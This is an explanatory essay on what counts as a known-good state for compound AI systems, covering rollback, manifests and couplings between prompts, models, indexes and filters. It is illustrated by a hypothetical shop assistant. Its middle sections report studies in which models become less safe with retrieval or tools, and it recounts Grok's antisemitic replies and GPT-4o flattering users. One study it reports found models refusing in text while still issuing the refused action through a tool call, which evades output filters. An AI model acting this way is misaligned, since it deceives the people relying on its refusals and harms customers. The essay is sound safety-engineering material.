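# What counts as a known-good state for a compound AI system

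## What is a compound AI system, and what does known-good mean?

A compound AI system is a product whose behaviour comes from a model working with other parts, such as written instructions, a searchable store of documents, programs that the model can call, and filters on what goes in and comes out. Each part is a component, meaning that someone can change it separately from the others. A known-good state is one that the system's operators can identify and restore, and for which they have evidence that the system as a whole behaves acceptably. Like a backup, it gives operators something to go back to when the system starts to misbehave.

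Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, observed that developers were increasingly getting the best results from systems with several components, while most attention went to the models. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, trace the term "compound AI system" to that essay and write such a system as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C is the set of other components, and D is the design, meaning how the parts connect and in what order they run. Two products with the same model and documents are different systems if one always searches the documents before calling the model and the other searches only when the model outputs a search request. Chen and colleagues separate models from other components, but for recovery it is simpler to count the model as one more component, since its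 provider can replace it just as a company can rewrite its own instructions.

### One refund request

A hypothetical shop sells kitchen goods online and runs a support assistant with five components: a hosted model, which runs on its provider's machines; a system prompt, which is the instructions the shop places before every conversation; an index of policy documents; a refund tool; and an output filter. A customer writes that a kettle they bought twenty days ago for £40 leaks, and asks for a refund.

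The search of the policy documents comes first, and most of the work for it happened earlier. The shop's software cut the documents into short passages and ran each one through an embedding model, which turns text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A retrieval index is the searchable store that results. When the customer's message arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector q, and the software compares q with the vector p of each passage. Chen and colleagues describe the usual measure, cosine similarity:

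cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The value is highest when the two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. The index returns the few highest-scoring passages, one of which contains the rule that customers may return faulty goods within 30 days for a full refund.

The software now joins the system prompt, the passages and the customer's message into one text and sends it to the hosted model. The system prompt contains instructions to follow the policy passages, to pass any refund above £100 to a member of staff, and to request refunds in a fixed format, with the order number and the amount in pence. The model outputs a request in that format for 4000 pence. No money has moved yet, because the model produces only text. The refund tool, which is ordinary code, looks up the order, instructs the payment company and returns a confirmation. The software adds the confirmation to the text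 and calls the model again, which now outputs a reply to the customer. Finally, the output filter scans the reply for card numbers and for promises that the shop does not allow. It finds none, and the customer reads that £40 is on its way. The output filter is a guardrail, which is a filter or rule that checks or alters what enters or leaves the model.

The model's provider, the shop's marketing staff, its lawyers, its payments team and its security team can each change one of these five components without asking the other four. But changing one component can break another, a dependence engineers call a coupling. For example, an older release of the refund tool took amounts in pounds, so using it with the present prompt would make the kettle refund £4,000. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that ordinary software has programs to check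 whether packages are compatible, but no such program checks couplings like the one between a prompt and an output format.

Counting five components also understates how much software such a system depends on. Cesarano and Monperrus examined a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems and found 4,664 direct dependencies, which pulled in 11,508 packages.

### Configuration and state

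The assistant's configuration is the set of component versions and settings in use at a given moment: the model, the prompt, the index build, the tool release and the filter rules. The shop can record this in a manifest, a file that lists the exact version of every component. Where a supplier allows it, the shop can also pin a component, fixing it to one exact version so that it cannot change unnoticed.

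The state consists of the configuration plus whatever the system has accumulated or relies on, such as memory of past conversations, caches of earlier answers, the policy documents themselves, the order database and the payment company's service. Suppose the kettle customer sends the same request again on Friday, word for word. The configuration has not changed since Tuesday, but the right answer has, because the database now contains a refund.

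Network engineers made a similar distinction. *NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011), the standard for a protocol that configures network devices, defines configuration data as the writable data needed to bring a system from its initial default state to its current one. State data is the rest, such as status readings and collected statistics. (In the usage above, the state includes the configuration.) The standard separates the two because irrelevant differences in statistics would otherwise dominate any comparison of two configurations, and restoring an archived copy would require separating out values that can't be written back. It also leaves user files and databases out of the configuration. That omission may matter little on a router, but on the support assistant it excludes the order history and everything the system has stored about its customers, which is much of what determines the next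 reply.

A rollback, the return of one or more components to an earlier version, can therefore restore the configuration while leaving much of the state unchanged. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns against treating rollback as an informal instruction to put back the old prompt. Recovery, it notes, may require tool versions, routing settings, the switches that turn features on and off, and information on whether the old version can still use the stored memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, considers an agent that takes an irreversible action because of a record later found to be poisoned, and finds that the vast majority of the surveyed systems provide no way to return to a known-good state.

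### Baselines, from missiles to routers

The older vocabulary comes from weapons engineering. In the late 1950s, engineers on the American ballistic missile programmes traced a number of failed tests to differences between the drawings and the missile on the launch pad. People had made hurried fixes without recording them. Configuration management grew out of this problem. *Engineering and Technology Management Tools and Applications* dates the US Air Force's manual on it to 1962 and NASA's manual for the Apollo programme to 1964.

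Its basic unit is the configuration item, a part that an organisation names, versions and controls as one thing. How finely to divide a system into items is a matter of judgement. *AFSCM 375-1 in Retrospect* (Bashaw and Gardella, 1967), a review of how the Air Force manual had worked in practice, describes a programme that divided its equipment into 115 items, each with its own specification to correct and approve. The paperwork overwhelmed a small staff, who got some relief by treating a package of several items as a single one. The shop has a similar choice on a smaller scale, since it can version the index as a whole or every policy document in it.

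A baseline is a configuration that somebody has formally approved as the reference for judging later changes. The *baseline configuration* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, requires a written set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and accepted as of a particular date, and that they may alter only through change control. Under change control, as the State of Missouri's *Configuration Management* summarises NIST's guidance, staff propose, review, test and approve a change, and analyse its effect on security, before making it. Monitoring then checks for unauthorised changes and other signs of configuration drift, the gradual departure of a running system from its recorded baseline. A configuration audit, in the *National Consensus Standard for Configuration Management*, verifies both that a product has achieved its required attributes and that it conforms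 to the released information defining it. For the assistant, this means checking that refunds are correct and that what is running matches the manifest.

A baseline records what people have agreed on, whether or not it works. In the Air Force manual, two of the three baselines covered programme and design requirements, and only one covered the product's configuration. The idea of a *good* configuration came instead from repairing machines that would not start.

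Microsoft's *Information on Last Known Good Control Set* (1993) explains that Windows NT 3.1 kept a backup of the settings from the last successful start. A start counted as successful if there was no critical error from a driver or system file and at least one user logged on. Microsoft's *What Happens When You Start Your Computer* explains that version 4.0 copied the settings it was using during startup, then replaced the stored "last known good" settings with that copy once somebody logged on. This simple test led to some odd advice. If a new video driver left the screen blank, the 1993 article told users not to log on blind by typing the correct keys, since that would have marked the broken settings as good. If the machine hung a minute after log-on, the new settings had already replaced the earlier good ones.

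On Juniper Networks routers, a person decides which configuration is known-good, whereas Microsoft's label followed from an event. Juniper's *Rescue Configuration* describes how the operator saves a known working configuration as the rescue configuration, separately from the numbered history of recent versions. The device loads it automatically if the active configuration becomes corrupted. Neither company's procedure itself includes a test of how the machine behaves under load or over time.

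### Three claims in one phrase

When the shop's staff say the assistant is back in a known-good state, they may mean that its state is the same as on some earlier date, that the combination passed its tests as a whole, or that it ran in service for a while without trouble. These claims rest on different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

Suppose the shop uses exact records to restore everything to how it stood on 3 March. Somebody had released a new prompt that day to stop complaints about the assistant's tone, and nobody had tested it. The shop has restored that state exactly but knows very little about it.

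Establishing that a state is the same also takes more than checking the configuration, which is where people tend to stop. If the payment company has changed its service since March, all five components can match the record even though the state has changed. Restoring the same selection of parts does not necessarily restore the system's behaviour either. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026), which proposes a language model with replaceable external memories, notes that recovering the old behaviour also depends on unchanged model weights, unchanged settings for generating text, and deterministic execution.

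A combination of components can pass tests on the morning the shop assembles it, with no earlier record of working. An evaluation is a repeatable test that scores the behaviour of a model or system. Suppose the shop's evaluation runs 400 refund conversations, each with a correct outcome, through all five components together. The new combination gets 396 right, well above the shop's threshold, and goes live. That afternoon the assistant sends £60 to the bank card of a customer who had paid with a gift voucher. None of the 400 conversations involved a voucher, so it is still true that the combination passed its tests, even though the assistant is paying out money wrongly.

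The opposite case is probably more common. A version runs for six weeks with no complaints and no evaluation, while refunding delivery charges that the policy excludes. Customers seldom report being refunded too much. Cesarano and Monperrus stress that AI systems degrade silently where other software would crash, and that the usual monitoring concentrates on speed and error rates. Six weeks without complaints is some evidence that the version works, but how much depends on what the shop was monitoring.

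All three claims can be true and the assistant can still fail the next morning. In January, for example, people start returning presents that somebody else bought. The assistant's state is the same as it was in November, when it had no trouble, but the requests, which are not part of that state, have changed.

A system that matches an earlier one isn't necessarily good, but evidence from testing the earlier one can count for it too. When the Air Force installed a tested system at a second site, repeating the full test programme would have cost too much, so Bashaw and Gardella proposed a shorter acceptance test for a system "essentially configured like" the one that had passed. This is sensible for hardware but riskier for the assistant, because "essentially" has to cover a trained model. Staff can compare two versions of a prompt and see what differs. But as Cesarano and Monperrus explain,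 nobody can infer a trained model's behaviour by inspecting it, so a small documented difference gives little assurance that the behaviour will differ only slightly.

### The last version and the last good one

Restoring the previous version in an emergency may not remove the fault. Suppose the shop releases version 41 of the assistant on Monday, and it tests and serves well. Version 42, on Wednesday, has a rebuilt index that accidentally omits the passage on the 30-day limit. Version 43, on Friday, changes the greeting. On Saturday a member of staff notices refunds for kettles bought a year ago. Going back one version would remove the new greeting but keep the fault. Version 42 contained the regression, the change that made some behaviour worse, so the last good version is 41. The staff could not have worked this out from the dates alone. They would have had to compare versions or try an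 ablation, which means removing one element at a time to measure its effect.

Windows NT had this weakness. According to the 1993 article, users could not undo a change that was more than one successful start old, because the first successful start had already copied it into the "good" settings. Microsoft also documented the opposite problem, a bug in version 3.51 that left "last known good" stuck at the original settings, so that choosing it discarded changes from later successful starts. A configuration that an operator designates, as on Juniper's routers, is not overwritten automatically, but it becomes outdated unless somebody replaces it.

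A compound system may also have no "previous version" to restore. Numbering the versions 41 to 43 makes sense only if the shop versions the assistant as a whole. If it does not, the prompt and the refund tool have separate histories, and the provider changes the hosted model on its own schedule. Cesarano and Monperrus even write that current AI systems "cannot be reverted back to known working assemblies". On Saturday, the staff can restore the previous version of one component, but the result may be a mixed configuration, a combination of old and new versions that nobody ever tested as a whole. If they pick the refund tool, they may get the release that took amounts in pounds, which ran without trouble for months, but with a prompt that asked for pounds.

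## Why can parts that each passed their tests be unsafe together?

The old refund tool and the current prompt each work well with a component that uses the same unit, so testing either one with such a component would not have revealed the £4,000 refund. In a compound system, a component's test environment consists mostly of other components, which someone can change after the test.

*Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as an emergent property, which exists only at the level of the whole system. Engineers can determine how reliable a valve is by examining the valve, but they can't call it safe without knowing what plant it is in. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, the legs set off a brief sensor signal as they unfolded, which the software treated as touchdown, shutting off the engines before the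 lander reached the ground. The signal was normal for such legs, and the software met its written requirements.

Leveson also describes what she calls asynchronous evolution, in which a safe system becomes unsafe because one part changes without matching changes to the parts that depend on it. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, reused guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket's different trajectory produced a number too large for the software to convert, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch.

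Rocket engineers could at least have looked up what range of numbers the old software accepted, but a trained model often has no document specifying the range of inputs it accepts.

### Debt between the components

Software engineers use "technical debt" to mean the extra work that shortcuts taken now will create later. In *Machine Learning: The High-Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014) warned that machine learning makes it easy to run up large maintenance costs at the system level. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) explained why in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Ordinary software stays manageable because strict boundaries between modules let engineers change one without disturbing the rest. But companies turn to machine learning precisely where they cannot write the desired behaviour down as rules, and without those rules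 it is hard to say where one component's responsibility ends.

What Sculley and colleagues call entanglement starts inside a single model. If a model takes inputs x₁ to xₙ and the typical values of x₁ change, the weight it gives to every other input may change too. Their slogan is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They had in mind models that engineers train on their own data, but the support assistant has a similar problem because its model receives the system prompt, the policy passages and the customer's message as one text. If the marketing staff add a sentence asking for a warm and generous tone, the assistant might start approving refunds for kettles bought 33 days ago, even though nobody has changed the 30-day rule. The slogan exaggerates, since most edits to a prompt probably leave most answers alone, but the staff cannot tell beforehand which answers will change.

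A correction cascade begins when engineers fix a model's mistakes in a later component instead of in the model. Suppose the assistant keeps refunding delivery charges, against the shop's policy. For a £40 order with £5 delivery, the model requests a £45 refund. The payments team can't alter the hosted model, so it makes the refund tool subtract the delivery charge, and the customer gets the correct £40. Then the provider releases a better model, which follows the policy and requests £40. The tool still subtracts £5, so the customer gets £35. Each further correction makes the better model harder to adopt. Sculley and colleagues call the end result an improvement deadlock, in which raising the accuracy of any one component harms the system.

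Undeclared consumers are systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. The shop's finance department might run a script that counts the replies containing "your refund is on its way" and sets money aside accordingly. If marketing changed the phrase to "good news, your money is coming back", the script would count zero refunds. The assistant would still pass its evaluation, because every customer got the right answer, and a manifest of its five components would not list the script.

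Sculley and colleagues suggest restricting access to a model's output, tracking changes in its behaviour separately for different kinds of case, and freezing a copy of any unstable input until someone has vetted the update. They acknowledge that frozen copies grow stale and need maintenance. Their argument rests on their experience of running such systems at Google, and they give no measurements of how often an improvement backfires.

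### Improvements that make the system worse

In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) defined this problem and tested for it. Suppose an upstream model v feeds its output to a downstream model w. Engineers replace v with v′, which does better on v's own test, and then retrain w on the new output to get w′. If w′ does worse on its test than w did, they call the change a self-defeating improvement. The retraining rules out the explanation that the downstream model had not yet adapted to the new output.

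To explain how this can happen, they split the downstream model's avoidable error into three terms. Let w* be the best downstream model that could exist, w† the best one that has to work from v's output, and w‡ the best of those that the engineers' chosen type of model can express. Writing ℓ for error, they get

ℓ(w) − ℓ(w*) = [ℓ(w†) − ℓ(w*)] + [ℓ(w‡) − ℓ(w†)] + [ℓ(w) − ℓ(w‡)]

The terms on the right are the upstream error, the approximation error and the estimation error. An update that improves v can increase any of them:

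- The upstream error grows when v′ discards something w needs. A model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may do so by representing all dogs alike, which ruins it for a downstream model that identifies breeds.
- The approximation error grows when the information is there in a form w cannot use, for instance when separating two classes now takes a curve and w can only draw straight lines.
- The estimation error grows when w would need more training examples than it has.

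With two upstream models there is a further possibility. If their errors tend to cancel out, correcting one of them removes the cancellation.

Wu and colleagues experimented with a system that detects cars and pedestrians from a pair of cameras, as a self-driving car might. An upstream model estimates disparity, the shift d of each point between the left and right images, and the system converts this to depth with z = C/d, where C is a constant of the cameras. The old version of the model was trained to minimise errors in depth, and the new version to minimise errors in disparity. The upstream test measures disparity, and the new version reduced the average error on it from 1.28 to 1.21.

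The retrained detectors mostly got worse. On a detection score from 0 to 100, one type of detector fell from 39.9 to 38.8 for cars and from 34.4 to 27.6 for pedestrians. The other type fell from 33.6 to 32.8 for cars and stayed at about 43 for pedestrians, though it lost two points on a version of the pedestrian score based on a view from above.

The formula for depth suggests why the car detectors got worse. A small disparity error δ at depth z produces a depth error of about z²δ/C, so training on depth penalises the same disparity error four times as heavily at 40 metres as at 20. The new model had lost that emphasis on distant points. Its disparity error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 for points within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that, and most cars in the images were far away.

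That reasoning can't explain the pedestrian results, since the pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new model was better. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, the new upstream model helped, with scores rising from 30.5 to 34.2 for one detector and from 44.1 to 46.1 for the other. The upstream improvement was useful only after a matching change downstream.

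Tests on one system and one set of driving images can't show how common such cases are, and the car detectors lost only about a point. But the shop is in one respect in a weaker position than these researchers, who could retrain every downstream model. A company that buys its filter from a supplier often has to use it unchanged.

### A better model and an unchanged filter

Suppose the assistant's model gives an unsafe answer 1% of the time, such as advice to mend a leaking kettle while it is plugged in, and that the output filter misses 5% of those answers. The share that reaches customers is the product of the two:

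P(escape) = P(unsafe) × P(missed | unsafe) = 1% × 5% = 0.05%

With the original model, 5 in every 10,000 answers are unsafe and get past the filter. The provider now offers a model that gives unsafe answers only 0.5% of the time. Staff who multiply this by the filter's known 5% miss rate expect 0.025% of answers, or 2.5 in 10,000, to be unsafe and get through. But the new model words its unsafe answers in a calm, helpful style, and the filter misses 40% of them. The actual rate is therefore 0.5% × 40% = 0.20%, or 20 in 10,000, which is four times the original rate and eight times what the staff expected.

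The 5% miss rate is a conditional probability that depends on which model wrote the answer, so it is a mistake to treat it as a property of the filter alone. Suppose a model with unsafe rate p and miss rate m is replaced by one with rates p′ and m′. Fewer unsafe answers get past the filter only if m′/m is smaller than p/p′. Halving the unsafe answers therefore helps only if the miss rate less than doubles, which here means staying below 10%.

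The shop's filter log would be misleading. The old combination blocked 95 answers in 10,000 and the new one blocks 30, so somebody reading the log would think unsafe answers had fallen by two thirds. They would learn that more unsafe answers were getting past the filter only by checking the answers it had let through.

Though the numbers are invented, filters do respond to such differences. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models as guardrails on 6,795 harmful requests and on 54,179 responses written by eight models, two of which also served as guardrails. Each guardrail gave its verdict twice, once on the plain conversation and once with harmless Wikipedia passages added, as in a system with a retrieval index. The added passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on requests and 8.4% of verdicts on responses. For requests, 72% of the changes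 turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. For responses, 64% of a hand-labelled sample of 150 changed verdicts had gone from right to wrong.

How often a guardrail changed its verdict also depended on which model had written the response. Two of the guardrails changed their verdicts least often on answers from Google's Gemma 7B, while a third changed its verdicts most often on them. These rates measure inconsistency, not missed answers, so they support the idea behind the calculation but not the jump from 5% to 40%.

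### Adding search and tools to a tested model

A provider usually tests a model's safety by sending it harmful requests and counting how often it refuses. The shop then connects the model to an index and a refund tool. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested how an index changes such results. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia, and had another model judge the answers. With the paragraphs, the share of unsafe answers rose sharply for eight of the eleven models. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, it rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

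Harmful paragraphs explain only a little of this. About 95% of the retrieved sets contained nothing harmful, but Llama 3 8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with those sets. In one case a model turned a document about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In others it added harmful details from its training, despite an instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training covered direct questions and did not carry over to summarising sources.

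The effect varied by model. With harmless paragraphs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%, and the models that were safest without retrieval mostly remained the safest with it. Gemma 7B appeared to improve, from 3.4% to 2.2%, but it also refused 22% of harmless questions, so at least some of its apparent safety came from failing at the task.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, separated the effect of a page's content from the effect of how it reaches the model. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and tested eight models, scoring each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). When they pasted the page into the prompt, the average score was 2.47. When the model had to fetch the same page with a tool and answer in one step, it was 2.66. When the model fetched the page first and received the harmful request in a second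 step, it was 2.44. Only the design, D in Chen and colleagues' notation, changed between the last two. The differences are modest, but the one between the one-step and two-step designs was statistically significant for seven of the eight models.

They also found that pages arguing against the harmful act, such as safety warnings, raised compliance by an average of 25% compared with no retrieval. Adding a safety leaflet to the shop's index is therefore a change to test like any other.

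Tools add a different problem, because a model can refuse an action in its text and still request it through a tool call. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a kettle bought a year ago. The assistant politely explains that the 30-day refund period has passed, but in the same output it requests a refund of 4000 pence. The output filter scans the reply and finds nothing wrong. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports this divergence in all six models it tested, and 219 cases remained even under system prompts that stressed safety. Changing the wording of the system prompt changed the share of safe tool calls by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and by 57 in the most sensitive.

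*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which tested five models on 2,304 prompts, also found that a model's refusals in chat poorly predict what it does with tools. In the worst cases, the model made unsafe tool calls for 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. The internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when they were choosing an action. Restoring it reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, so the weaker signal is at most part of the explanation. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes models that refused in words after they had already issued the search request. In a small pilot, training a model to refuse in text sometimes carried over to its tool calls, but the same training did not work cleanly on every model.

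Many of these experiments used small or older models, so they don't show whether better models still have the problem. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) provides some newer evidence by placing models, including OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, inside software for scientific research. In the most striking case, software called DrugAgent raised the success rate of harmful requests by 70 percentage points and lowered the model's score on a hard science test by 34. Other combinations of model and software became less safe while their science scores rose, so a team that tested only for competence could miss the loss of safety.

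The same work shows that refusals alone are a rough measure of safety. GPT-6-Luna by itself gave harmful answers to 2.7% of direct requests but explicitly refused only 46%. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that refusal rates fell on all four of its benchmarks once models could search, and that safety instructions in the prompt only partly restored them. A fall in refusals does not necessarily mean an equal rise in harm.

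### Grok, July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it published antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company had updated code that prepares the model's input. This update contained deprecated code that added old instructions to the input. The update was live for 16 hours, until xAI switched the chatbot off on X. The company said the underlying language model did not contribute to the fault.

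The staff used ablation to identify three instructions. The first was that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third was to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and avoid repeating what the post already contained. xAI explained that with these instructions, Grok prioritized matching earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over answering responsibly or refusing.

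An instruction to match the tone of a conversation would be unremarkable in a shop's support assistant. On X, the chatbot applied it to threads that already contained extremist posts, while another instruction encouraged it to give offence. Testing the model alone could not have revealed this problem. xAI says that it tests each new model first by itself and then connected to the chatbot, with the system prompt and tools. But a change to the surrounding code introduced this fault, when there was no new model to test.

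After someone altered Grok's prompt in May 2025 and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI promised measures to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). In July the instructions came in through code, so checking the prompt file would not necessarily have shown them.

Some observers doubt that a stray update explains the episode. Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had openly told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, linked the chatbot's shift to the right to a change in its system prompt (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called the company's account a flimsy excuse and blamed Musk's efforts to build his own politics into the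 model. Engadget notes that some of the replies came without any prompting towards such views, which weakens the idea that Grok was mirroring its users.

The timing supports xAI's account of what triggered the events of 8 July. So do its ablations, though xAI published only their conclusions. But two sets of instructions had changed within days of each other, and the old lines may have done so much damage partly because of the new ones. If so, blaming either set alone would repeat the mistake of testing components separately. A single prompt line can matter in ordinary products too, as Anthropic found with its coding tool, Claude Code.

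### When components can change separately

Companies still have good reasons to build systems from separate parts. If every change required testing the whole system, they might leave a known fault in place for weeks. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026) argue in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* that a separate guardrail makes safety a property of the system and lets safety guarantees hold across different models. Staff can then inspect and update the guardrail without changing the model.

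Whether a guardrail still works after the model or prompt changes depends on what it checks. Suppose the refund tool has a rule, written in ordinary code, that refuses any amount larger than the customer paid for the order. It will reject a £4,000 refund for a £40 kettle whichever model requests it and however the request is worded, so the shop can change the model and the prompt without weakening that protection. A filter that has learned to recognise unsafe text doesn't offer the same protection, because its miss rate depends on the text it gets. When Nawal and colleagues added such a filter to the input and output of their systems, harmful compliance remained elevated.

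Fixed rules catch only the errors that somebody thought to write a rule for. The £60 refund that went to a bank card instead of a gift voucher was for the right amount, so it would have passed a check on the amount. For learned components, Wu and colleagues suggest narrowing the interface, for example by calibrating a model's scores so that 0.8 means the same thing before and after an update. They propose this as a research direction and did not test it.

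Some evidence also suggests that learned components can improve a system more or less independently. In a question-answering system that sent easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one, Gravara and colleagues found that adding retrieval raised accuracy by 3.6 to 4.6 points with every pair of models they tried. But the best number of passages to retrieve depended on how the system divided the questions. It was 5 when most went to the large model and 15 when most went to the small one. At least for accuracy, a team could safely decide to add retrieval separately, but it would miss the best combination if it tuned either the number of passages or the division of questions while holding the other fixed.

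Companies can also test a component inside the running system. In an A/B test, some requests go to the new version and the rest to the old one, and staff compare the results. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (Prasad, 2026) describes doing this for single components at Salesforce, for instance with a new retrieval model while the language model stays the same. It reports that the time to improve a model fell from two or three weeks to two or three days, but this is a company's account of its own platform, and elsewhere the paper gives the gain as "weeks to hours". The paper also reports that measuring each model separately failed to reveal problems in the whole system, such as an agent exceeding its time limit even though each model met its own.

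An A/B test of this kind is much better evidence than a test in isolation, because the new component runs with the real versions of the others. If the shop had tried its new model on 10,000 conversations and checked the answers that got past the filter, it would probably have found about 20 unsafe ones instead of 5. But the result applies only to the combination that was tested. If two teams each test a change against the old system and the shop then releases both, it is running a combination that neither team tested.

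*MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that detects faked medical images and improves itself in rounds while in use. One version accepted seven changes in a single batch, each safe on its own. The balance between its accuracy on real images and on fakes then reversed, so that it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, and ten further rounds did not restore the earlier balance. OpenAI suspected that a combination of several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, caused GPT-4o to begin flattering its users in 2025.

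Testing one change at a time can also lead a company to reject changes that belong together. Suppose the shop's supplier offers a new filter, trained on the new model's way of writing. It misses only 4% of the new model's unsafe answers but 30% of the old model's. The share of answers that escape is then:

| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.05% | 0.30% |
| New model | 0.20% | 0.02% |

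Compared with the old model and old filter, four times as many unsafe answers get past the filter when a team tests only the new model, and six times as many when it tests only the new filter, so a team that tests either change alone rejects it. The new model and new filter together are the best of the four combinations, but a team only finds this by testing them together. If the shop releases both and later goes back to the old model because customers dislike the new one's tone, it gets the worst combination, with fifteen times as many unsafe answers reaching customers as before the rollback.

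## What has to be recorded to identify a state?

The shop that went back to its old model but kept its new filter also needed to record that the new filter works only with the new model. Cesarano and Monperrus include this kind of record in their definition of versioning. They require that operators can pin the system to a "coherent, reproducible assembly of artifact versions" and that compatibility between those versions is declared and enforced. Operators can then identify, rebuild and return to any configuration they have run.

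Ordinary software comes close to this. When a programmer adds a package, a package manager works out which versions fit together and writes them into a lockfile. The lockfile of Deno, a program for running JavaScript, contains an exact version and a hash for each package. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. Anyone who downloads the package later can recompute the hash and reject the file if the hashes differ.

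Cesarano and Monperrus counted 11,508 packages behind 48 projects, relying mostly on package managers, so their count describes the part of an AI system that lockfiles can already handle. Even there, for every line of code an operator chooses directly, dependencies bring in nearly four more. The count leaves out GPU drivers, which package managers can't resolve, and the couplings between prompts, models and indexes.

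### Four couplings

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a larger base model behaves. Engineers train it while keeping the base model's weights frozen, so it amounts to a list of corrections to those weights. If a base weight is 2.0 and the adapter's correction is −0.3, the combined weight is 1.7. If the publisher then updates the base model and that weight becomes 1.2, the same adapter produces 0.9, a value nobody trained or tested. Cesarano and Monperrus call the result undefined behaviour. The adapter still loads without an error as long as the two files have compatible shapes.

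A retrieval index works only with the embedding model that produced its vectors. Suppose the old embedding model turns the kettle customer's question into (1, 0) and the passage on faulty goods into (0.9, 0.1). Their cosine similarity is 0.99, so the index returns the passage. A new embedding model turns the same question into (0, 1). It would also place the passage near the question, but the index still contains (0.9, 0.1) because nobody has rebuilt it. The similarity is now 0.11, so the index returns other passages instead. If the new vectors had contained more numbers than the old ones, the search would have stopped with an error and the staff would have noticed.

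Prompts depend on how a particular model behaves. Developers write "return only valid JSON, no preamble" (JSON is a common data format) because the current model occasionally adds a preamble, as tianpan.co's *Your Model Update Is a Breaking Change* (2026) explains. The shop's refund tool expects an order number and an amount in pence. If a new model put "Here is the refund request:" before them, the tool would reject the request and the customer would not get the refund.

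The right guardrail threshold depends on how often the model itself refuses. Suppose customers ask the assistant 1,000 times a month for dangerous advice, such as how to bypass a kettle's safety cut-out. The model refuses 950 times and gives 50 unsafe answers. The output filter blocks any answer that scores above 0.8 on a scale of danger. At that threshold it misses a fifth of the unsafe answers, so 10 reach customers. The staff accepted this because a lower threshold blocked too many harmless answers about kitchen knives. If a new model refuses only 800 times, 200 unsafe answers reach the filter and it misses 40. The filter is as accurate as before, but the staff would no longer choose a threshold of 0.8.

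Software could check some of these couplings fairly easily. An adapter's record can include the hash of its base model, and an index's record can include the hash of its embedding model, so a program can compare the hashes before the system starts. A program can also check that a refund request has the right fields, but only after the model has produced it. The threshold has no hash to compare, so the shop has to run an evaluation on the model and the filter together.

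Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lockfile for the whole AI system. It would pin every component and declare which ones belong together, so a program could detect combinations that break those declarations. They present this as a research direction and have not built it, but parts of it exist. *Primitives as Code*, a handbook for practitioners, shows a lockfile with a version and a hash for each package of written instructions that a coding assistant uses.

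### A manifest for the support assistant

For the shop, such a file might look like this, with shortened hashes:

| Entry | Recorded value | Has to match | How the shop can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's own code and packages | release 3.8, hash 7c1e… | – | Hash |
| System prompt | version 12, hash b20f… | Hosted model, refund tool | Hash |
| Text generation settings | temperature 0, hash 58aa… | Hosted model | Hash |
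| Refund tool | release 5.2, hash 4d9a…, amounts in pence | System prompt, payment service | Hash |
| Embedding model | hash e83b… | – | Hash |
| Output filter | base model 11f6…, adapter c07d…, threshold 0.8 | Adapter with base model, threshold with hosted model | Hash |
| Policy documents | copy from 3 March, 02:00 | – | Snapshot |
| Retrieval index | copy from 3 March, 02:10 | Embedding model e83b…, policy documents | Snapshot |
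| Orders and stored conversations | copy from 3 March, 02:20 | – | Snapshot |
| Hosted model | provider's name and dated version | System prompt, filter threshold | Not at all |
| Payment company's service | interface version 8 | Refund tool | Not at all |

The shop can hash any finished file it holds. A hash identifies the file but cannot be used to restore it, so the shop also has to keep the file.

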